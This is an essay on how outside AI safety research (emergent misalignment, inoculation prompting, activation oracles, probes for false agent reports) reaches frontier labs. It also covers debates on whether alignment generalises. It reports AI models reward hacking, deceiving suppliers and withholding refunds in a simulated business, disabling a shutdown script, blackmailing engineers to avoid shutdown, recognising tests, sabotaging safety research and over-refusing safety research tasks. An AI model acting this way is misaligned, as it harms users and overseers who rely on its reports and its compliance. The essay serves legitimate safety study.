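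Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed on 7 April. By then Anthropic called the tool an "activation verbalizer", to distinguish its training method from Karvonen's. In the Mythos audit, the tool's descriptions suggested that early versions of the model had sometimes tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic warned that the tool may invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Auditors therefore look for ideas that recur across several neighbouring words, which Anthropic treats as solid evidence. This is sensible, but it works better for identifying a model's broad concerns than for establishing exactly what it knew.

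*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* presents the Mythos card as encouraging for outsiders because the method went from publication to use in a frontier model so quickly. The essay omits the Opus 4.6 audit, which makes the gap even shorter. But Anthropic staff had helped write the paper and had trained an oracle on Claude Haiku 3.5 before the paper came out, so the company didn't have to find it or work out whether the method would run on its models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Euan Ong, who ran those Claude experiments, then became lead authors on the follow-up. Outsiders without such co-authors should expect a longer wait.

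An earlier contribution came more clearly from outside. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and trained a model to do it. On the secret-keeping tests, an oracle trained only on their data did about as well as the best earlier tools for looking inside a model. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts Anthropic's tool for open models, lists Pan's and Karvonen's work among its foundations.

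The same essay counts emotion vectors as another piece of new research that Anthropic quickly put to use, but Anthropic cites the method as its own recent work, so this is not a case of a developer adopting outside research. An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers find by comparing stories in which a character feels one emotion, such as calm, with stories about other emotions. Anthropic used these vectors to study why Mythos sometimes took destructive actions. The essay dates the emotion vector paper to 9 April, two days after the card. Anthropic also describes the related persona vectors, which represent character traits, as its own prior work.

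### Emergent misalignment

The best example from outside researchers began with the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general. In February 2025 Betley and colleagues, including Evans and Daniel Tan, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

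Developers have reason to worry about this, because they can easily train a model on bad behaviour by accident. Suppose a lab rewards a model for code that passes certain tests. The model may learn to write code that passes those tests and does nothing else. Cheating to get a high score in this way is called reward hacking. If learning to cheat also makes the model deceptive elsewhere, a fault in one set of coding exercises affects the whole product.

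The original experiments also suggested a possible remedy. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was just as insecure, but writing it was now a reasonable response to the request.

Two groups turned this into a general technique in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) came mainly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, with co-authors at universities and the UK's AI Security Institute. It proposes telling the model to do the unwanted thing during training, then removing the instruction before using the model. In a toy example, the researchers trained a model on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the finished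 model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The same technique reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues took three datasets that cause it, including one with no harmful content, only odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but much less of the general malice. For the insecure-code dataset, an instruction describing the code's subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the errors did not. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's character less.

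Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Inoculation Prompting*, were much closer to Anthropic. The two lead authors were in its fellowship programme, two others were on its staff, and the team also presented the work on Anthropic's alignment blog. They tested the method on four problems. In one, they trained a small model entirely on cheating solutions to coding exercises. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct code than before training, presumably because it still learned the programming language from the cheating solutions.

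The exact wording of the instruction can matter a lot. On a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour from the untrained model usually work better, so developers can compare instructions this way, but they still have to know which behaviour to ask for. One of the researchers said in the discussion under the joint announcement, also called *Inoculation prompting*, that general instructions to get reward by any means had worked less well than specific ones.

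### Which developers use inoculation prompting

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the technique in reinforcement learning for its production models, as MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025. In that report, the technique cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have said publicly that it uses the technique, though either could be doing so.

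This technique causes very little inconvenience. A developer adds a sentence or two to its training prompts and leaves the data, the scoring and the software alone. The developer also avoids the harder job of finding and fixing every exercise that a model can cheat on. In Shlegeris's model, even a lab under little pressure might use it.

Tan's group may not have caused the adoption. The two groups discovered late in their work that they were studying the same thing, and agreed to publish together under the name Tan's group had proposed. The other group included people from Anthropic, so Anthropic would probably have had the technique at about the same time, under a different name, without Tan's group. The earlier discovery of emergent misalignment looks more important. Anthropic might have come across the effect in its own training, but the outside experiments had already shown what to look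 for. In the Mythos card, Anthropic applies the idea to a minor incident. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while an internal signal associated with guilt was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding this could promote worse behaviour through effects like emergent misalignment.

### A remedy that can hide the fault

Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. In their simplest experiment, which didn't use inoculation, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

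They found the same pattern with insecure code. A version of GPT-4o whose training data was 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. Training a model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either.

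Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. It eliminated the misalignment on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when the model was given the original instruction or harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. A developer that relies on the standard tests could therefore release a misaligned model without knowing it. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features, so its models may have less of this hidden misalignment than the ones in the experiments. Dubiński and colleagues worked on a small scale with artificial data. They still think the remedies may be worth using if developers know about the weakness.

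Outside researchers discovered the problem, helped invent the remedy, and then found a fault in it. Someone who measured only adoption would count the remedy as the success. Finding the fault may be just as valuable if it stops Anthropic from trusting a clean test result too much.

### Faults that outside testers found

Outside researchers sometimes bring a developer a complaint about a particular model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in an audit that Claude models often refused to help with research on AI safety. Anthropic built a test for this kind of refusal and reported the results in the Opus 4.6 card. The institute also checked the new model. Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The audit may not fully explain the drop, since a company has other reasons to want fewer refusals. But Anthropic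 kept testing for the problem and included a section on it in the Mythos card.

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. Opus 4.6 earned the best result so far, partly by fixing prices with competitors and lying to suppliers. It told one customer that a refund was coming, then reasoned that it could save $3.50 by not sending it. Anthropic published the findings and warned its customers to take more care with prompts that tell the model to maximise one narrow measure of success. The warning is a real use of outside work, but a smaller response than a change in training. Andon Labs also limited what Anthropic could do by sharing the transcripts only briefly, on condition that the company used them only to diagnose the problem.

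Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release but gave no formal assessment. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted whether its behaviour was good evidence of anything, and better experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. The developer was willing to use Apollo's work, and Apollo was willing to do it, but the release schedule didn't allow enough time. Apollo's four-month placement at OpenAI should at least give it more time.

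The cases differ in how much Anthropic had to do with the original work:

| Work | Who produced it | Published | First documented use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Outside researchers | February 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Recognising a risk in training |
| Inoculation prompting | Two groups, one with Anthropic staff and fellows | October 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Limiting that risk |
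| Activation oracles | A MATS fellow, with Anthropic co-authors | December 2025 | Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Auditing models |
| Refusals of safety research | UK AI Security Institute | By February 2026 | Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | A new test |
| Misconduct in a simulated business | Andon Labs | By February 2026 | Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | A warning to customers |
| Emotion vectors | Anthropic | April 2026 | Mythos card, April 2026 | Studying destructive actions |

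The contributions that came entirely from outside were all discoveries of problems. People at Anthropic helped develop both of the outside methods that the company later used. Six cases from one company can't establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that outsiders can show that a model misbehaves if they can query or retrain it, while fitting a remedy into a lab's training takes knowledge that only the lab has.

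When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the training against harmful behaviour used conversations in which the model had no tools. Anthropic later added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to these conversations. This substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model acted as an agent, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A student could have suggested such a simple fix, but would have had no way of knowing that the tools were missing.

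### Proposals that no developer is known to use

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues, also mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed a replacement for inoculation prompting. An instruction can't inoculate a model against behaviour that the model won't or can't produce on request, such as hate speech that its safety training makes it refuse to write. Their method uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model and later remove. They first train one adapter on examples of the bad behaviour alone. Then they attach it and keep it fixed while they train a second adapter on the real data, which mixes good and bad behaviour. Because the first adapter already supplies the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Finally, they remove the first adapter.

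In nine experiments, the basic version suppressed bad behaviour strongly and left fewer of the hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues had found, but it also lost more of the good behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Other versions kept more of the good behaviour but suppressed the bad less, and one left considerably more triggers than the basic version. The results varied too much for Riché and colleagues to say how large the overall improvement was.

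No developer has said that it uses these adapters. They may be too new, but a lab that already has inoculation prompting would also have to build and maintain extra infrastructure for an uncertain gain. The published experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's reported results came from reinforcement learning. To persuade a lab, the team would probably have to show a clear improvement under conditions closer to the lab's own.

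Improvements to activation oracles face a different obstacle, because Anthropic, whose staff had worked on the original, had already stopped using the recipe being improved. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on better conversations, using activations from several layers at once, and strengthening their signal when they enter the oracle. By the time it appeared in June 2026, Anthropic had been using its own training method for months. Outsiders can still use the improvements on open models, and some might carry over to Anthropic's method.

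An outside researcher can also have the right idea without contributing to a lab's work. While Anthropic was developing its pair of models that describe and rebuild activations, the researcher Chalnev independently came up with a closely related design. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of it only as they were writing their paper. Chalnev couldn't have known that Anthropic was already working on the problem, because in February Anthropic had said only that it would describe its training method in future work.

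### How far the record can be trusted

These cases are easy to find because somebody at Anthropic wrote them down and cited the papers, but the failures are mostly invisible. By September 2026, about thirty later posts on the forum where inoculation prompting was announced had linked to the announcement. Several offered variations or alternatives, such as "spillway motivations" and "inoculation midtraining". Without the routine reporting that Necula proposed, outsiders cannot tell what share of such proposals succeeds, and a researcher who judged the odds from the successes alone would be far too optimistic.

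The record can also make adoption look rarer than it is. A lab that uses an outside method for commercial reasons may prefer not to tell its competitors. Ideas also spread through conversations and job changes, which leave no citation. So the lack of documented cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is only weak evidence that they adopt less outside research than Anthropic does.

Even when a lab's use of outside work is well documented, it is hard to know what the lab would have done without it. The best available evidence is near-simultaneous discovery, which suggests that outsiders made less difference in two of the cases. Tan's group and Anthropic's fellows developed inoculation prompting in parallel, and Chalnev and Anthropic's own staff arrived at nearly the same design for describing activations. When a method is close enough to current practice for a lab to adopt it within weeks, the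 lab's own researchers are often close to finding it too. Outsiders probably make more difference with work that nobody at the lab was about to do, such as teaching a model to write bad code and then asking it about something else.

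## How researchers make work that developers want to use

Owain Evans's group, which ran the bad-code experiment, has an unusually good record of getting labs to act on its work. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* attributes this mainly to the group's choice of problems. The group found a fault that labs couldn't ignore, and the labs then put their own money and staff into it. Outsiders who work this way can leave the remedy to the lab, but getting a lab to use a particular method is harder. Neel Nanda has given the most detailed advice on how to do that. He leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models and is trying to get its methods into Gemini.

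### Findings that a lab can't dismiss

According to the same essay, Evans said in a talk that good results have to be extremely clear. Ideally, a researcher can state the finding in one or two sentences with few caveats. The effect should appear consistently, nothing else in the network should explain it, and it shouldn't depend on tiny differences. The group's best-known result easily meets this standard. A model trained to write insecure code also started praising Nazis. Someone at a lab can understand that in ten seconds and decide whether to try it on their own model.

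Ruling out other explanations takes more work. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Evans described how his team did this. The team trained GPT-4o on almost the same examples with the security holes removed, and the misalignment went away, so training on code wasn't enough to cause it. The version in which users asked for insecure code was another control, and it suggested that the holes alone weren't enough either. The team also asked a small group of people to predict the result before seeing it, and the group didn't expect it. Such a survey is an easy way to check that a finding isn't obvious, and it gives some idea of whether a lab was about to find the same thing.

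A newer study by the group, on what it calls value leakage, involved no training. The researchers asked Claude models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. The models tended to give a lower probability if the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI didn't have this effect, so the models weren't just giving investors more optimistic answers about AI companies in general. Anyone with an account can check this, and it would be awkward for Anthropic to leave it unfixed.

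A finding can still need caveats later, as the insecure-code results did after the group discovered hidden misalignment. Evans's standards also favour big effects, although small ones can matter a lot in a popular product. He himself points out that if a billion people use ChatGPT, a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour affects many of them.

### Nanda's turn to pragmatic interpretability

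Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model arrives at its answers. Their most ambitious aim has been to reverse-engineer a whole network, to be able to say for sure, for example, that it contained no deception. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had turned away from this aim over the previous year. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. It now picks problems that it thinks people have to solve for advanced AI to go well, and judges its work by whether the work helps with a measurable task.

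The team starts from a goal for future systems, which it calls a North Star. One such goal is to stop models from acting differently when they know they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team chooses a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing a behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and move on to complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

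Anthropic supplied the team's favourite example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test (t) and on one about talking to a real user (u). While the model worked, they changed its activations h to

h − c × (t − u)

where c sets the strength of the change. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave a day after the announcement, stressed how crude this was. After years of work on understanding networks completely, the thing that helped was one subtraction based on a single pair of prompts.

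Nanda's team has its own example, a model that seemed to resist being switched off. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems on a computer, a message warned it that the machine would shut down before the model finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down". This looked like a drive for self-preservation, which people who worry about AI have long predicted.

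The team began by reading the model's reasoning. Gemini's written reasoning was that it was supposed to finish the problems and couldn't if the machine shut down. Sometimes it guessed that the script was the real puzzle. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. Nanda told Wiblin that the model also complied when they said they would delete it after the task and install a better one. If it had been trying to survive, it should have resisted most then. So the model was confused about its instructions, and the team finished the project without using any of its specialised tools. Nanda had thought the danger might be real, while his manager, Rohin Shah, had expected a boring explanation.

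### Winning over the people who decide

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that many safety measures colleagues would be happy to see won't happen for a long time unless the safety team does them, because nobody at a large company has the job of looking for everything it has missed. He said he had been badly wrong to think of a company as something like an efficient market, where somebody would already be doing any safety measure that made money and nobody would allow one that didn't. If he is right, labs would have done less of the adopted work on their own than the cases of simultaneous discovery suggest.

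According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a model care about four things:

- whether the method solves a problem that matters to them
- what it does to the rest of the model's performance
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how hard it is to build into the existing system.

He thinks academics often fail to check their methods for side effects. For example, a monitor that stops users from planning cybercrime is no good if it keeps flagging ordinary conversations.

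The difficulty of building a method into an existing system is even easier to forget. Nanda imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", in which his team has found the part of the model's activations that represents being ethical and wants to turn it up. The extra arithmetic would be a minuscule fraction of the model's computation. But engineers have carefully optimised the code that runs Gemini, and many other teams depend on it. Each team would have to check whether the change could break something. A separate classifier that only reads the finished text will meet much less resistance.

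Nanda's main advice is to find colleagues who want the method for their own reasons. A product team may want to monitor a model's reasoning to catch cheating on tasks, which makes the model less useful. Once that monitor is running, the safety team can ask to add a check for scheming, which is easier than asking for a new system. Writing the code first also helps, because a busy engineer then only has to accept it.

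Outsiders can do little of this, and Nanda doesn't think they should try to. He suggests they try to convince a lab's safety team that a method is worth the team's time. The team can then test it on the lab's models, using evaluations that outsiders may not know about. He recommends writing to someone who joined within the past year rather than to the head of the team, who has no time. He praises Redwood Research and METR for talking to people at labs throughout their projects instead of waiting until the end to look for an audience.

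He thinks a technical adviser whom decision-makers trust can have a lot of influence inside the company, and he attributes much of Shah's influence to this role. Such an adviser has to say when a demonstration seems alarming but isn't, as with the shutdown case. Otherwise, nobody will listen when the adviser warns them about a real danger.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Developers seldom publish a list of the research they want, but Anthropic did in 2025. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of the company's alignment team considered important. The team members wrote it because they kept meeting researchers who wondered what work they could do today that developers "will find useful" for making future systems safe.

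| Area | Some of what the team wanted |
|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | Tests that track real-world impact and don't quickly become too easy |
| Measuring alignment | Grounds for trusting a model that behaves well in the lab but could do great harm |
| Understanding models' thinking | Ways to tell when a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasons |
| Control | Monitors that work even if the model tries to get round them |
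| Oversight | Training methods for tasks that people can't judge reliably |
| Robustness | Defences that adapt to attackers, and better measures of the harm from misuse |
| Other | Removing dangerous knowledge, and preventing failures among many interacting agents |

Some of this would help sell a chatbot, but much of it concerns models that didn't exist yet. The list is therefore evidence that developers want help with more than their next release, though it's easy for a company to say it would like something.

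The team left out most of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to decode a network's internal algorithms, and referred readers to another Anthropic team's blog. It warned that the list wasn't comprehensive. It didn't offer to coordinate or support the work, and it lacked the capacity to pursue many of the problems itself. A researcher who solved one would have no assurance that anyone at Anthropic would try the solution. The team also wrote little about what would make a solution acceptable, such as how much it may cost or how often it may fail. Nanda's four points are more useful for that.

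### One idea on its way to a lab

One entry on Anthropic's list concerns monitors that read a model's activations. The team thought them promising but not yet reliable enough for products. Suppose a doctoral student takes this up. She has noticed that coding agents sometimes claim to have run tests that they never ran, and she wants to catch them with a probe, a very small classifier. It turns the agent's activations h into a score

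s = w · h + b

and raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold. She trains it, which means finding good values for w and b, on examples of true and false reports.

The student first needs a model whose activations she can read. The leading developers mostly sell access to text, so she uses a model with public weights. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, published in July 2024, listed other things that would help outsiders, including early access, fine-tuning and versions without safety filters. At the time, Anthropic was giving some researchers $1,000 or more in credits, but it was giving only one fine-tuning or deeper access. If the student's idea were to change how a frontier model learns from the start, she would have to drop it here, because training such a model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according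 to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

An effect can also be hard to see in a weak model. Evans's group saw much less misalignment when it trained weaker models on the insecure code, so it might have missed the effect without GPT-4o. Evans says his team still finds it harder to study whether good behaviour spreads in the same way, because it lacks the training tools that frontier labs have.

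The student then needs realistic examples. At first she tells the model to lie about its tests, and the probe does very well, but only because it has learned to detect her instruction. Google DeepMind warns of a similar problem, a lie detector that works only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". A lab would ignore her work at this stage. She spends three months collecting runs in which the agent gave false reports unprompted. On these, the probe catches 80% of the false reports and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones.

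Researchers disagree about how realistic an experiment has to be. Nanda's team doesn't consider tiny models, or even models deliberately made misaligned, reliably useful to study, because their quirks may not appear in other models. Evans would like to see more work on deliberately misaligned models, as long as they resemble ones that could arise by accident. His own work supports him, because an artificial experiment may be good enough if it leads a lab to run a realistic one. Anthropic thought his contrived insecure-code experiment was worth repeating under conditions close to its real training, and there a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

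Next, the probe has to fit into a working product. Say the lab's agents complete 10 million tasks a day and give a false report on 1 in 1,000. The probe would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 false reports, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only 7% of its alarms would be right, so the lab would drop it. The student raises the threshold until only 0.01% of true reports set off the probe. It then catches only half of the false reports, but five out of six alarms are right. The probe takes very little compute to run, but somebody at the lab still has to get the activations out of the code that runs the model, because the student has never seen that code.

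Then someone asks how the probe compares with the simplest alternative. The agent's computer logs every command, and a ten-line script can check the log to see whether the tests ran. The script catches nearly every false report and raises almost no false alarms. No lab would choose the probe over the script, and the student could have learned this in her first week.

Nanda's team learned the same lesson after more work. It spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many parts that people can hopefully recognise as concepts. For the first half of the year, the team measured how accurately it could rebuild the activations from these parts, and learned little about whether the method was useful. When it tried the method on practical tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But for detecting or changing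 a concept the researchers already had in mind, they worked less well than simple probes and subtractions like the one in the Sonnet case. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

The student can save part of her idea by applying it to lies that no one can catch by checking a log. Suppose an agent notices a security flaw in its own code and reports that it found none. The simplest alternative to her probe is to have a second model read the agent's reasoning, which catches 60 of every 100 hidden flaws. Her retrained probe catches only 50, but 20 of those are among the 40 that the second model missed, so together they catch 80. She can now say in one sentence that the probe catches half the hidden flaws that a model reading the agent's reasoning misses.

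Even then, somebody has to collect new examples and retrain the probe for the lab's model, because each model represents things differently. If the safety team is busy, the idea goes unused even though nothing is wrong with it. The student's chances are much better if she has a mentor at the lab or goes to work there, because she can then do the retraining herself.

Fellowships are the usual way to arrange this. By mid-2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years, and about seven of them were working at frontier companies. One, Arthur Conmy, was running the DeepMind group that tries to get interpretability methods into products. Owain Evans has mentored more than 30 junior researchers, according to his MATS profile. He has also recruited through the Astra Fellowship, which pays people for six months, and expected to hire some of them afterwards. But Transformer reported in late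 2025 that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years and that getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

### What researchers give up

Researchers who follow this advice depend on developers for models and feedback, and even close collaborators may get little feedback. Evans's group worked with Anthropic on persona vectors, but he told 80,000 Hours that he knew only what the company had made public and didn't know whether it used that exact technique.

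Developers also have some control over what people publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected a project to cause trouble avoided it. Outside researchers don't face this review unless they write with lab staff, but many have friends, former colleagues or partners at the labs, and they may be reluctant to criticise people they know or hope to work for.

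People in the field reply that these ties let information move quickly, and Transformer's sources said researchers generally handle the conflicts in good faith. Much useful work also doesn't need a lab's help. Nanda says anyone could have done the shutdown study on an open model, and Evans's group didn't need Anthropic's permission to show that Claude's forecasts favoured Anthropic.

Another drawback is isolation from academic review. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing old methods. A group of researchers has compared the study of scheming in AI to attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when small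 groups of enthusiasts read too much into what they saw.

Safety researchers answer that review is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research likens to three years in other fields. The reviews can also be poor, since some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the reviewing.

Nanda's proxy tasks can partly replace a reviewer, because it is hard to dispute that a method has failed a test, but the researchers choose the test themselves. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but objects that it doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy task had stopped measuring progress toward the real goal. Google DeepMind answers that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own work and replace the task if necessary, though someone who doesn't share their assumptions would probably notice the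 problem sooner.

The most serious drawback may be that researchers neglect problems no developer has yet. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have done it, least of all if they had considered only plans they expected to produce results within ten years. When there is no good proxy task on today's models, Nanda's team usually advises waiting for more capable ones. Waiting is sensible for most problems, but not for one that first appears in a model that is already dangerous.

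The team doesn't want everyone to stop ambitious work. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and its advice is about what an additional researcher should work on. Nanda says a safety team can start on a problem six to twelve months before the rest of the company sees the urgency. He thinks a lab's risk rules can create that urgency early. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, people at DeepMind became keen to develop safeguards before a model reached the level the company considers dangerous. But this works only for dangers someone has thought to write a rule about, and before 2025 hardly anyone would have written one about emergent misalignment.

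## Whether methods that work on today's models will help with more capable ones

Developers want methods that work on the models they have, but the worst dangers would come from much more capable later models. A lab that adopts a method today lowers those dangers only if the method keeps working on the later models or leads researchers to one that does. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who both lead alignment teams at Anthropic, have each written about how likely this is. They agree that current models behave fairly well and that nobody yet knows how to align a system far smarter than people. They disagree about how reassuring the good behaviour is.

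### Leike's case for progress

In early 2025, Leike was getting nervous as labs scaled up reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Some researchers had long feared that enough RL would produce agents with hidden goals of their own. Several of the first models trained with a lot of RL behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception. Leike wrote a memo about this for his colleagues at Anthropic, but in *Alignment is not solved* he admits that it "didn't age well".

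Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best one so far.

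A model might do well on such audits because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed it. The finished model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less, which is hard to explain if it behaved well mostly because it knew it was being tested. Leike concludes that test awareness has some effect, but that it is small compared with the real progress.

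He was most struck by how simple the fixes were. In one well-known set of fictional scenarios, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some example answers, RL exercises and data for its reward model, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero.

Other researchers have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because each new model is only a little better than the last.

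But Leike's comparison stops at the end of 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer, so GPT-5.2's good audit results seem to have been a poor guide to how its successors would act.

### Training that carries over to other situations

Part of the fall to zero is also less impressive than it looks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like the ones in the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

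The team had tried several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The test gave the model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Without this training, Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

| Added training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
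| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last kind of data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading someone's oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model has no tools and takes no action. This data resembles the test much less than the other data, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like text. On separate audits, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct.

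The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. A Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4 misbehaved because of gaps in its safety training. In their view, the model responded to the unfamiliar test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and acted as AIs in stories often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So the team also tried training on documents about the constitution together with fiction about admirable AIs, few of which involved blackmail. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later RL.

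These results are good news for researchers who work on today's models, because a method that needs few resources changed behaviour in situations that its inventors hadn't trained for. But the model that gave the advice and the model that faced the dilemma were equally capable. The experiments show that good behaviour can spread from one kind of situation to another. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on whether it lasts as models get smarter. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL exercises reward cheating.

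Even among models of similar capability, a method can help some much more than others. OpenAI reported that using RL on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness improved models' results on a wide range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker ones on others. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better data than they used.

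In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was gloomier, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice experiment, in which one method carried over and another didn't. But Lindsey was writing seven months after it came out, so the successes so far probably haven't given the company a reliable way to make alignment training generalize.

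### Hubinger's reasons for expecting harder problems

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, adapting it from a document for his colleagues. He thinks fairly well of today's models. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would, he would probably pick Claude.

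Hubinger borrows a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo moon programme, or settling P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. If researchers only have to find visible faults and train them away, alignment is about as hard as the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he thinks it may well be as hard as Apollo, and that success with current models is weak evidence against this because the hard parts of the problem haven't come up yet.

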